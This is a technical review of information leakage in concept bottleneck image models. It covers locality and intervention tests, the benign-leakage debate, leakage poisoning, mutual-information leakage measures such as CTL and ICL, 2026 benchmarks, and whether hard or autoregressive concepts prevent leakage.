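*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a concept's score changes when an image is altered outside the concept's local region, the smallest part of the image that determines the concept. The most severe test searches for the change outside that region that moves the score most. The paper applies this test to images in which every position holds a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so that one shape gives no information about another. All the models got every concept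 and label right, but the changes moved the scores by at least 0.4 on average, out of a possible 1, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer models. Altering the right side of an image could therefore reverse a model's answer about the shape on the left.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a search of this kind can fool most neural networks, and the altered images may not resemble any that the model will be given in use. A milder test blacks out part of the image. With the triangles and squares, blacking out a shape changed the scores for that shape's concepts by 0.50 on average, while blacking out a different shape changed them by only 0.05. The seven-layer model that completely failed the severe test did well on this one.

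The bird model failed a check that blacks out parts of the image. Hiding the relevant body part changed a concept's score by 0.113, only slightly more than the 0.107 change from hiding an unrelated part. In one photograph, hiding the tail didn't alter the prediction for tail colour. Raman and colleagues attribute this to the model inferring tail colour from the head or body. Giving every bird of a species the same concept labels encourages this kind of inference.

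Raman and colleagues treat locality and leakage as separate problems, and a model can have either problem without the other. A concept predictor that recognised the species and filled in a perfect 0 or 1 for tail colour would violate locality without leaking anything, whereas the parity model leaked without violating locality. Their third test is closer to a test of leakage, because it measures the largest difference in score between real images with the same true value for a concept. Leakage requires such differences, but they can exist without carrying any useful information. These differences shrank when the training images covered more combinations of concepts, falling to 0.14 on the birds with half of the available combinations.

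### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable. People expect models to be accurate, and when the concept list is incomplete, the label predictor can get the missing information only through leakage. On this view, the remedy is to control where the leaked information goes.

The definition of benign leakage splits each concept's representation into an aligned part A, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a residual R, which doesn't. In a model with extra unlabelled units, A is the ordinary concept score and R is those units. The leakage counts as benign under two conditions:

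- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residuals hold all the information about the label that the input has and the true concepts lack.
- Localisation: for each concept, A adds as much information about the label, given the rest of the layer, as the true concept adds, given the other true concepts.

These conditions are not fully decisive, because an ideal arrangement can fail one of them. In the coin task, if the first coin is A and the second is R, both coins are where they should be and corrections work perfectly. Sufficiency holds exactly, because R supplies the missing half bit. But localisation fails, because the first coin provides 0.31 bits about the label on its own and 0.5 bits once the second coin is known.

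The conditions can also hold in a model that responds badly to every useful correction. Suppose a knee's label records whether it has a bone spur, and the concept predictor gets this wrong for one X-ray in ten. An unlabelled unit is 1 when the concept predictor is wrong and 0 otherwise. A label predictor that reverses the spur score whenever the unit is 1 will always be right. But when a radiologist corrects a wrong score, the unit stays at 1, so the label predictor reverses the corrected score and gets the label wrong. Sufficiency holds because the unit adds no information about the label once the true concept is known, and localisation holds because the score and the unit together determine the true concept.

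Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can raise the expected squared error by an arbitrarily large amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that no property of the concept layer can guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the label predictor.

The practical part of the proposal does train the label predictor. It adds a term, L_int, to the joint objective, which becomes

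L_Y + λ L_C + λ_int L_int.

L_int is the label loss after the true values replace all the predicted concepts, with the residuals left unchanged. It would penalise the bone spur model for reversing a corrected score. It also promotes sufficiency. With the true concepts in place, the lowest loss that a flexible enough label predictor can reach is H(Y|C,R), which equals H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). Training can't change the first term, so lowering this minimum means increasing the information that the residuals add about the label beyond what the concepts provide. In a model with no residuals, L_int trains the label predictor on true concepts, as independent training does.

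### A leaky model that looks clean

Espinosa Zarlenga tested L_int on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. Without L_int, several leaky designs did not become more accurate on this shortened list when true values replaced their concept scores. With all 112 concepts, the same designs improved under correction, though less than an independently trained model, so a test on the standard benchmark would have overstated how well they respond to correction. Adding L_int made them correctable on the short list too.

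The main example is the model with 500 unlabelled units mentioned earlier, compared here with the independently trained one.

| Check | Leaky model with L_int | Independently trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Top-five weights shared with an independently trained model | 4.31 | 4.45 |

The last row compares the label predictors, which are linear. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model and counted how many matched. The leaky model shared 4.31 of the five with the independent one on average, almost as many as two independent models from different training runs shared with each other. A leaky model trained without L_int shared only 2.01. The leaky model trained with L_int was also more accurate across the range of interventions.

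Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that this leaky model is no less interpretable than the clean one by the field's own measures. Critics who disagree should offer a testable definition of interpretability. On this reading, the leakage does no harm, and it raises accuracy by about 26 percentage points.

The other reading, which the accuracy figures support, is that these checks can't detect the leakage. The leaky model identified far more birds with equally good concept scores, and after several corrections it did better than the independent model did with all 22 true values. Those concepts alone can't explain that, so many of its correct answers must depend on the unlabelled units. Espinosa Zarlenga makes the same observation and takes it as a sign that the model leaks. The two readings therefore give the same account of what the model does and differ only on whether it should concern a verifier.

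The comparison of weights is weaker evidence than it appears, because a list of the top five inputs leaves out the combined effect of the other 517. Five concepts with a weight of 1 can add at most 5 to a species' total, while 500 units with a weight of 0.05 and values around 1 could add 25. The unlabelled units also have no fixed range, so one with a small weight and large values can matter more than a concept with a large weight. The similar rankings show that the leaky model uses its concepts much as the clean one does, but not how much of the answer comes from them. Weights are even less informative in concept embedding models, because each one applies to a single component of a vector and nobody knows what the component means.

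Another argument in the defence is that incomplete concepts can't fully explain any model's predictions, leaky or not, so the clean model offers the same partial explanation with worse accuracy. This confuses explaining a bird's species with explaining the model's answer. If the label predictor receives only twenty-two concepts, those concepts fully explain why the model gave its answer, even a wrong one, although they can't fully explain why the bird belongs to its species. Someone who wants good predictions and a way to correct them has reason to prefer the leaky model, but the clean model is better for a verifier who needs to know what the answer depended on, despite its lower accuracy.

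### Training on the intervention test

An intervention test is useful when the model has not been trained how to respond to a changed concept. If its answer then changes sensibly, that is some evidence that the model uses the concept as a person would. L_int trains the model to do well on this test, so passing it is weaker evidence.

Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments started with an ordinary opaque network that had no bottleneck and no concept loss. During training, the true values of the 22 concepts replaced the outputs of 22 chosen neurons in its second-to-last layer, and L_int penalised the resulting label errors. The trained network became more accurate as true values replaced more of these outputs, just as a concept bottleneck model should. Without interventions, the chosen neurons predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 80.79%. Espinosa Zarlenga sees this as evidence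 that L_int encourages localisation by itself, because reusing the neurons that already receive a concept during corrections is simpler than encoding it somewhere else.

That AUC is well above chance, so the network had partly learned the concepts. But it is also well below the roughly 94% AUC of the models trained with concept labels, and the network could still use all its other neurons. Its success under correction shows that it had learned to accept 22 additional inputs, but not that it relies on those concepts without corrections. Once a model has trained on corrections, passing the test is good evidence that the correction mechanism works, but much weaker evidence about how the model normally reaches its answers.

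Training on corrections can even create a new form of leakage, which Parisini and colleagues call alignment leakage. Training a concept embedding model usually involves replacing some of its concept probabilities, chosen at random, with the true values. A correction always selects the vector that matches the truth, so the network can improve its predictions by putting more information about the label into that vector than into the other one. Parisini and colleagues found this leakage on the data with three hidden numbers, where it increased with more training on corrections and a larger λ, but not on dSprites or 3dshapes. In an affected model, a correction supplies extra information about the label along with the true concept, which makes the intervention test look more favourable.

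L_int trains a model only for the case in which someone has corrected every concept, but a radiologist might correct only two. Verghese and colleagues trained models with unlabelled units on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts, then corrected each model's concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss at some point rose above its level before any correction.

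The increases were small. At the worst point in an order of corrections, the loss averaged 0.0054 above its starting value, so the problem is common but mild in these models. Verghese and colleagues reduced it with a second term, L_mono, which penalises any single correction that raises the loss. The average increase at the worst point fell to 0.0004, though 51.4% of the orders still included a harmful correction. They suggest that partial corrections create combinations of scores and residuals that were rare in the label predictor's training data. Harm was also greater when the concept set left out more information about the species, which is the situation benign leakage is meant to address.

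### When the images change

These tests all use images like the ones in training. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tried corrections on images that differ from the training images. Their main test added noise that makes scattered pixels very dark or very bright, in at most a tenth of each image. A person can still see the concepts in such an image, so an expert's corrections ought to help.

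Corrections help an ordinary bottleneck model. Each one replaces a score with a constant, so once every concept is correct, the label predictor receives the same values whether or not the image was noisy. Concept embedding models, however, were still much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones after every concept was corrected, because the corrected vectors still contained information from the damaged image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. The leaked information makes up for missing concepts on images like those in the training data, but it causes errors when the images are unfamiliar.

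They propose, as a minimum standard for corrections, that after an expert supplies some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from those concepts alone. Otherwise the expert would do better to ignore the model and look up the most likely label for those concepts. Under noise, most of the designs that allow leakage fell below this standard, including a version of the concept embedding model trained specifically on corrections. This suggests that such training doesn't protect a model when the images change.

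Their own design, MixCEM, gives each concept two constant vectors, for "present" and "absent", and adds information from the image to them. It adds less of this information when the concept prediction is uncertain, since predictions tend to become less certain on unfamiliar images. Training also includes a loss for the constant vectors alone, so the model learns to make predictions without the added information. MixCEM usually met the standard under noise, but fell short on one dataset and briefly on another.

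Testing only on clean images would not have revealed the difference between MixCEM and an ordinary concept embedding model. With a quarter of the bird concepts and no corrections, MixCEM identified 74.5% of the clean photographs and the ordinary model 74.4%. With noise in 5% of the pixels, MixCEM identified 29.7% and the ordinary model 24.1%. MixCEM's designers acknowledge that if the damage to an image hides a concept from the expert too, nobody can correct it, and some of the misleading information may remain.

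*In Defense of Information Leakage* cites this work among the safety objections to leakage, along with the worry that leaky models learn shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga calls such concerns legitimate but sets them aside because shortcuts affect neural networks in general. That is true, but people choose a concept bottleneck partly so that shortcuts will show up in the concept layer, and a shortcut in the residuals won't show up there.

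The sufficiency condition makes this worse because it requires the residuals to keep *all* the information about the label that the concepts lack, including any shortcut that works in the training data. In Koh and colleagues' experiment, which pasted each bird species onto its own background, the background would help identify the bird even with the true concepts if the concept list was incomplete, so using it would lower L_int. The same holds for a patient's sex or the hospital that took the X-ray, if either predicts the diagnosis. Correcting the concepts would leave that information in the residuals, and it would partly explain why the corrected model did well on familiar images.

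## How can leakage be measured directly?

A verifier can try to measure leakage directly by estimating how many bits of information a concept score holds about another variable, then subtracting the bits that the concept's true value holds about that variable. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* defines two such measures. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures surplus information about the label, and the interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures surplus information about other concepts.

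### Surplus bits in a single score

Write cᵢ for the true value of concept i and ĉᵢ for the model's score for it. Then

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ;y)/H(y)),

and for a pair of concepts i and j,

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

A model's CTL is the average over its concepts, and its ICL is the average over all pairs. The subtraction allows for relationships that really exist. Bone spurs do accompany severe arthritis, so a bone spur score ought to help predict the grade, and only the excess counts as leakage. (Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 paper prints a different formula for ICL, which requires a variable to carry more information about a concept than the concept itself does. No variable can do that.)

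This example reuses the two coins from earlier. The label is still "both are heads", but the concept list now includes both coins. The four possible outcomes are equally likely.

| First coin | Second coin | Label | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Tails | False | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tails | Heads | False | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Heads | Tails | False | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Heads | Heads | True | 0.9 | 0.9 |

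Every score is on the correct side of 0.5. The second score has one value for heads and one for tails, so it contains the same information as its coin and its CTL is zero. The first score has two values for heads, and 0.9 appears only when the label is true. This score therefore contains all 0.81 bits of information about the label, while the first coin contains only 0.31. The first score's CTL is 0.81/0.81 − 0.31/0.81 ≈ 0.62, and the model's CTL is the average of the two scores' CTLs, 0.31.

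For ICL, the true coins share no information, so there is nothing to subtract. The scores share 0.5 bits, because a first score of 0.6 or 0.9 determines the second coin, and this happens half the time. The first score has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the second has 1 bit, so the ICL is 0.5/√1.5 ≈ 0.41.

Parisini and colleagues count one model as leakier than another if its CTL and ICL are both clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one model has higher CTL and the other has higher ICL, the comparison is undecided.

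Both measures are differences, so lost information can cancel out leaked information. Suppose the two scores in the table were swapped, so that each reported the other's coin. Each score would still carry 0.31 bits of information about the label, as the correct coin does, and the scores would still be independent. CTL and ICL would therefore both be zero. Concept accuracy would reveal the swap, because it would be only 50%. A low CTL is therefore informative only when the concept scores are also accurate.

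Irrelevant noise can also lower the ICL without changing how much information the scores share, because the ICL is calculated by dividing by the scores' entropy. If such noise split each value of the first score into two slightly different ones, that score's entropy would rise from 1.5 to 2.5 bits and the ICL would fall from 0.41 to 0.32.

### From samples to bits

The probabilities in the coin table are known, but for a real model they have to be estimated from a limited number of examples, and a soft score may never take the same value twice. If the scores are sorted into bins, the estimate depends on the width of the bins.

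Parisini and colleagues use a standard estimator, due to Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, that works with distances instead. It treats each example as a point whose coordinates are the two variables, finds the distance to that point's third-nearest neighbour, and counts how many examples lie within that distance on each variable separately. The counts are small when the variables are closely related, because examples that are close on one are usually close on both, and large when the variables are unrelated, because many examples are close on one but far apart on the other. Smaller counts therefore give a higher estimate of mutual information.

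A leakage measure should at least be close to zero for a model that has no leakage. Parisini and colleagues tested this with independently trained hard models. If such a model's concept predictor is accurate, its zero-or-one output ĉᵢ is almost a copy of cᵢ, so the two terms in each subtraction are nearly equal. CTL and ICL stayed close to zero on all the datasets, including those with strongly related concepts. This is a check on the measures more than a finding about hard models, since any accurate hard score almost automatically gives values near zero.

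The older Oracle Impurity Score, which Espinosa Zarlenga and other researchers proposed in 2023, failed the same check. It trains a small neural network for every ordered pair of concepts to predict the true value of one concept from the model's score for the other. The AUCs of these networks form a grid, and the impurity score measures how far this grid is from one built with true concept values. Hard models had impurity scores about as high as those of soft models with substantial leakage. Two features of the method help explain this. Training the networks involves chance, so repeated measurements of the same model varied widely. The distance between the grids also increases when a concept score predicts another concept *less* well than the true value does, so ordinary errors can count as impurity. The method also doesn't use the label, so it can't measure surplus information about the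 label.

The estimator's bias depends on the number of dimensions, so with concept embeddings, subtracting an estimate for a yes-or-no concept from an estimate for a 16-number vector would be misleading. For these models, Parisini and colleagues skipped the subtraction and used data whose true concepts share almost no information. As λ rose, each vector held more information about its own concept, but also more about the others, while the CTL and ICL of the model's concept probabilities fell. A verifier who measured only the probabilities would have seen leakage fall even as it rose in the vectors that the label predictor receives.

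### How far to trust the scores

To validate the measures, Parisini and colleagues trained soft models with different values of λ and correlated each measure with the intervention score. This score is the accuracy lost to leakage when true concepts replace predicted ones. They used the three datasets from their matched pairs, each in a version with nearly unrelated concepts and a version with related ones. The table gives the correlations.

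| Data | CTL | ICL | Oracle Impurity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden numbers, nearly unrelated | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| dSprites, unrelated | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 3dshapes, unrelated | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Three hidden numbers, related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, related | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, related | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

CTL beats the Oracle Impurity Score on all six rows. ICL beats it on only three, although Parisini and colleagues say it does so on every row. CTL accounts for between 29% and 71% of the variation in the intervention score, based on the squared correlations. The lowest correlation, 0.54, just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). CTL also did worse on each dataset when the concepts were related, as medical and bird concepts normally are.

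A leaky model can have a perfect intervention score, so any correlation with that score can prove only so much. These results suggest that CTL detects leakage that disrupts corrections, but they are weaker evidence that it detects leakage that does not disrupt them.

Within those limits, the measures support the earlier account of what causes leakage. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons, and giving a linear label predictor too complicated a task increased it in seven of nine. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, at a higher value for raw scores than for probabilities. When λ exceeded about 10, some models began to leak more again or failed to learn the task.

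### Leaks that no single score contains

CTL uses each concept score separately, and ICL uses two at a time without the label. A counterexample invented for this report shows what these measures can miss.

Let the label y be a fair coin, and let two concepts be fair coins that have nothing to do with y or with each other. The model scores a present concept at 0.90 and an absent one at 0.10, but it adds a small shift of 0.02 to the first score when s₁ = 1 and to the second when s₂ = 1. The first shift, s₁, is another fair coin. The second is s₂ = s₁ XOR y, meaning that s₂ equals s₁ when the label is 0 and differs from it when the label is 1. If both concepts are present, the four equally likely cases are these:

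| Label | s₁ | s₂ | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Neither score alone gives any clue to the label. A first score of 0.92, for example, occurs once with each label. The scores also do not help to predict each other, because each combination of shifts occurs equally often. CTL and ICL are therefore both exactly zero, even though checking whether the two shifts match reveals the label with certainty. A better estimator would not change these values.

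A real model computes its scores from the image, so s₁ would have to be some balanced feature unrelated to the label, such as whether the background is lighter than average. The label predictor would also need to be non-linear to compare the shifts. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this, because a plain shift in one score would be enough. That could change if developers selected models by their CTL and ICL, as Parisini and colleagues recommend for choosing λ, or used such a measure as a penalty during training. Either practice would discourage plain shifts but not joint ones. A milder form of joint leakage has already appeared without this pressure in one of Mahinpei and colleagues' models, where a missing concept could be recovered from two units together but not fully from either alone.

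Makonnen and colleagues avoid this blind spot by measuring the whole layer at once. Their measure is

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c),

where c and ĉ now stand for all the concepts and all the scores. It is the number of bits that the scores add about the label for someone who already knows every true concept. In the counterexample it equals one bit, the maximum possible.

In the coin table, however, the same measure is zero, because the two coins already determine the label, so the scores can't add anything. CTL was 0.31 there. Both values are valid because Makonnen and colleagues measure whether the layer as a whole carries more information about the label than the concepts as a whole, while CTL measures whether each score carries more than its own concept. A verifier who reads the scores one by one needs CTL too.

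To estimate their measure, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the scores. Each classifier's average loss, the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct label, estimates the uncertainty that remains about the label. With unlimited test data, this loss is never below the true uncertainty, and a poor classifier's loss is above it. A poor first classifier therefore makes leakage look larger than it is, and a poor second one makes it look smaller.

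They tested the method on artificial data with 50 or 200 concepts. Some input features determined the concepts, and the others influenced both the label and the concept scores. Assigning more features to the concepts left fewer to leak, so the estimate should have fallen, and it did in nearly all configurations. The results depended heavily on the choice of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable, whereas random forests often gave negative estimates, which are impossible for a real quantity of information. The experiment tested only whether the estimates moved in the right direction, not whether the number of bits was correct.

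### Comparing accuracies instead

Leakage can also be measured through accuracy, which is easier to estimate than information in bits. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above the ceiling that the true concepts impose. The paper's example uses Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with eight broad concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". Since a T-shirt, a pullover and a shirt are all tops, the true concepts allow at most 60.0% accuracy. A standard concept bottleneck model reached 91.2%, so by this definition about 31 percentage points of its accuracy were leakage.

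Kalampalikis and colleagues' own soft model stayed at about 57% accuracy without a side channel because each class could use only certain concepts. The class "T-shirt", for example, could use only "tops". When they removed that restriction and treated the concepts as independent, accuracy rose to 90.3%.

A surplus of 31 points is strong evidence of leakage, but the test cannot detect leakage when the concepts are complete, because the ceiling is then 100% and no model can exceed it. The 3dshapes model would pass this test, even though it lost two thirds of its accuracy when its scores were rounded.

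Debole, Passerini and colleagues (*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, 2025) make the comparison more sensitive by starting with concepts that ought to be useless for predicting the label. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They then train one linear classifier on the true values and another on the model's scores, first for the weakest concept, then for the weakest two, and so on. Their leakage score is the average amount by which the second classifier outperforms the first, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

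They applied it mainly to models that get their concept labels from a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, rather than from people. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes, a standard model with human labels scored 0.41 and the others scored between 0.42 and 0.99. On the bird photographs, the standard model scored 0.10 and the others scored at most 0.02.

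The low bird scores may understate leakage. One of them belongs to a "label-free" model whose concept scores were among the least accurate in the comparison, yet it identified species nearly as well as the standard model. Its low leakage score is probably due to the same cancellation that affects CTL. The true bird concepts predict the species so well that inaccurate concept scores can rarely beat them, however much other information they contain. Debole and colleagues also warn that a linear classifier can miss information stored in a non-linear form, as in the XOR example.

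### Training on meaningless concepts

A more drastic test makes the concept labels meaningless and checks whether the model can still predict the class. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a lorry might get the labels of a rose. The labels remain as common as before and occur in the same combinations, but they are unrelated to the image or its class. A model retrained on them should do no better than chance if it can predict the class only through the meaning of its concepts.

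On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, random guessing would score 1%. A hard model and Park's own model, which both pass on zeros and ones, scored 1.0%. A model that samples its concepts from a joint distribution scored 5.0%. The label-free model scored 65.3%, compared with 64.8% when it trained on the proper concept labels.

That model has 892 concepts, each a real number computed from CLIP's rich encoding of the image. CLIP is a network that matches images with text. The model's label predictor seems to need only a few hundred different measurements of the image, regardless of what they are called, much as Mahinpei and colleagues' parity model could work with random concepts.

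The label-free method normally discards concepts that it fails to learn. Park had to switch this off for the test, because with shuffled labels the method would have discarded every concept. The result therefore shows how much information such a layer can carry without meaningful concepts, but not that the ordinary model's predictions don't depend on what its concepts mean. Corrections give some evidence on that point. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, correcting 50 of the 143 concepts lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%, while the hard model's rose from 86.8% to 89.3%. The shuffling test also requires retraining, so it evaluates a training method and can't certify a particular finished model.

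*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for finished models that needs far fewer resources and no true concept labels. The model's own concept scores are rounded to 0 or 1 and fed back as if they were corrections. If accuracy drops, as it did for the 3dshapes model, the label predictor relied on information that rounding removes, though this may include legitimate expressions of uncertainty.

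### Two benchmarks from 2026

By late 2026, researchers had begun to include leakage in broader benchmarks. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured CTL for six supervised models on the bird photographs and on two datasets that label the parts of objects. Hard models scored almost zero on all three datasets. Soft models scored higher, especially on the two object-part datasets. The paper suggests that the soft models' near-perfect concept accuracy probably limited how much they leaked.

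Their accuracy figures suggest the opposite. One of the datasets, PartImageNet, has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a predictor given the true concepts identifies the correct class about 12% of the time.

| Model on PartImageNet | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three hard models | 98% | 9% to 10% |
| Standard soft model | 99% | 71% |
| Concept embedding model | 98% | 75% |
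| Ordinary network, no concepts | – | 77% |

The standard soft model predicted its concepts almost perfectly and still beat the ceiling by 59 points, which limited leakage can't produce. CTL may look modest here because it averages over individual scores. If the 158 classes were equally common, identifying one would take about 7.3 bits. Forty scores that each leaked a different 0.18 bits could together supply all of it, yet the average CTL would be only 0.025. A verifier should therefore not assume that a CTL of a few hundredths is harmless in a model with many concepts.

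The benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues uses pictures of fictional robots, sorted into two types by a known rule about their body parts, so the researchers could remove a concept and trace the effect. In one experiment, the concept list covered only six of the ten kinds of feet, so it couldn't describe the feet of 40% of the test robots. The embeddings of a concept embedding model still contained the missing information, since a separate classifier trained on the embeddings of those robots recovered the shape of their feet with 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained on robots with familiar feet did much worse on the unfamiliar ones, with 30% to 90% accuracy, and the model itself made little use of the information. CTL and similar measures detect information present in a representation, whether or not the label predictor can use it.

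The opposite failure, a misleadingly low score, is more serious for a verifier. An energy-based concept bottleneck model, or ECBM, learns to score how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together. As Skirzyński and colleagues describe it, the model uses one encoding of the image both to detect the concepts and, until someone makes a correction, to predict the label. The label doesn't have to pass through the concept scores, so hiding label information in them wouldn't improve the prediction. CTL and ICL could both be close to zero here because they measure a layer that the prediction bypasses.

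The effect of corrections on the robots fits this description. The "standard" model in the bottom half of the table is a label-free one.

| Concepts and model | No corrections | At most one per robot | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts from the true rule, standard | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Concepts from the true rule, ECBM | 87.3% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Concepts labelled by CLIP, standard | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
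| Concepts labelled by CLIP, ECBM | 83.8% | 66.2% | 72.9% |

With CLIP's labels, correcting at most one concept per robot lowered the ECBM's accuracy by more than 17 points. A correction makes the model use its concepts, which predict the label much less accurately than the image does. Learning the concepts also affected the answers indirectly. On the incomplete list, an ECBM retrained without the concept terms in its loss was 8 points more accurate, apparently because learning the concepts had made the shared encoding less informative about the label. But the concept scores of an uncorrected ECBM are a second set of predictions about the image, made alongside the answer and not used to reach it. Detecting this requires testing what the answer depends on, which measures such as the Sidechannel Independence Score are designed to do.

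## Do hard or discrete concepts stop leakage?

A hard concept bottleneck model rounds each concept score to 0 or 1, which prevents leakage through the score's exact value. For example, probabilities of 0.02 and 0.30 for "black wing" both become 0, so the difference between them is lost. However, the pattern of ones and zeros across all the concepts can still leak information.

### What rounding removes

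Lockhart and colleagues repeated the parity task, in which the model never sees the digits its concepts describe. Accuracy was 67.3% with soft concepts and 50.5%, which is chance, with hard concepts. The hard concepts turned every image into the same row of zeros, so the label predictor had no information to distinguish one image from another.

Quantising a score to several levels instead of two is a weaker version of the same remedy. In the earlier coin-toss table illustrating CTL, the first coin's score was 0.6 when only that coin was heads and 0.9 when both were. Rounding to the nearest whole number merges these values, but rounding to the nearest quarter gives 0.5 and 1, which still show whether the second coin was heads. A score with five levels can hold up to 2.3 bits, while a yes-or-no concept needs at most one.

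Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. To keep some of it, Lockhart and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the concept predictor many times with random neurons switched off. They rounded the result of each run and then averaged the zeros and ones. On their dataset where an undetectable concept is itself a clue to the label, this raised accuracy from 51.9% to 95.2%, while accuracy on the parity task stayed at 50.2%. When they averaged the scores without rounding them first, parity accuracy rose to 64.9%, so the leak had returned. The average of the rounded results is still a real number, though, and the runs will disagree more on inputs near a concept's boundary, so the method reduces leakage but doesn't rule it out in principle.

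### Room for a hidden label

Identifying one of 200 equally common bird species takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. Each hard concept can hold one bit, so eight of a model's 112 concepts are enough to give every species its own code. If the model used eight concepts this way, they would match their labels only about half the time, but with the other 104 correct, the average concept accuracy would still be about 96%.

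Matrix embedding, a technique from steganography (the practice of hiding messages), could encode the species with fewer wrong concepts. It assigns 15 concepts to four overlapping groups so that each concept belongs to a different combination of groups, which uses every possible combination except "none". Each group gives one bit, according to whether the number of its concepts marked present is odd or even. Changing one concept flips the bits of exactly the groups it belongs to, so changing at most one concept can produce any four bits. Two sets of 15 concepts give eight bits, so the layer could encode the species with at most two wrong entries in 112, an error of under 2%. The original bird models got about 3% of their concepts wrong without any code.

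The full bird list creates no incentive for this, because each species already has its own concept profile. A shortened list could create one if training rewarded such a code. Independent training doesn't, because the label predictor learns only from true concepts and so can't learn to use a code, and producing one doesn't reduce the concept predictor's loss. In sequential training, the label predictor can learn to exploit patterns in the concept predictor's mistakes. Joint training can reward both parts for developing a code together.

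Joint training can bring back the leakage that rounding prevents. A rounded score doesn't respond to small changes in the network, so training can't improve it gradually. A common solution is to treat each probability as the chance of drawing a 1 and average the label predictor's outputs over the possible draws. Suppose "is 4" gets a probability of 0.30 for even digits and 0.02 for odd ones, although none of them is a 4. Suppose the label predictor gives "even" a 100% chance when it receives a 1 and a 45% chance when it receives a 0. The average is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 61.5% for even digits and 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.45 = 46.1% for odd ones. These fall on opposite sides of 50%, so the model classifies every digit correctly, even though its label predictor receives only zeros and ones. A verifier should therefore ask how a "hard" model was trained and whether it rounds or samples.

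There is little evidence that ordinary training finds such solutions. Park describes a hard model trained jointly on a sampled average of this kind, and hard models did no better than chance in the test with shuffled concept labels. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* compares training methods on the birds after removing the most predictive half of the concepts. The Oracle Impurity Score was 14.3 for independently trained hard models, 15.7 for jointly trained hard models and 16.3 for jointly trained soft ones. This is the expected order, but the differences are small and only weak evidence, because the score is also above zero for hard models that have no impurity.

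### Predicting one concept at a time

Hard models usually predict labels less accurately than soft ones. Havasi and colleagues attributed part of the gap to concept predictors that treat concepts as independent and so allow impossible combinations, such as fur with scales.

Their autoregressive predictor settles the concepts in a fixed order. A small network for each concept receives the features of the image and all the concepts already drawn, so that

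p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) × p(c₂|x, c₁) × p(c₃|x, c₁, c₂) × …

Once the model has sampled "fur", the probability of "scales" falls to almost zero. The model samples 200 complete lists this way and averages the label predictor's predictions over them.

Corrections are harder because an expert may correct a concept late in the order, after the model has drawn earlier concepts that the correction should affect. Havasi and colleagues fix the corrected value, draw the other concepts as usual, and weight each resulting list of concepts by the probability the model assigns to the corrected value given the concepts before it. If the expert reports scales, the lists that contain fur get a weight near zero, so the answer depends almost entirely on the lists without fur.

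The table gives their results on the bird photographs. The middle column counts a photograph only if all 112 concepts are right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model used only ones and zeros, and its accuracy was within half a percentage point of that of the leaky soft model with λ at 0.01. So on this dataset, most of the leaky models' accuracy advantage didn't depend on leakage.

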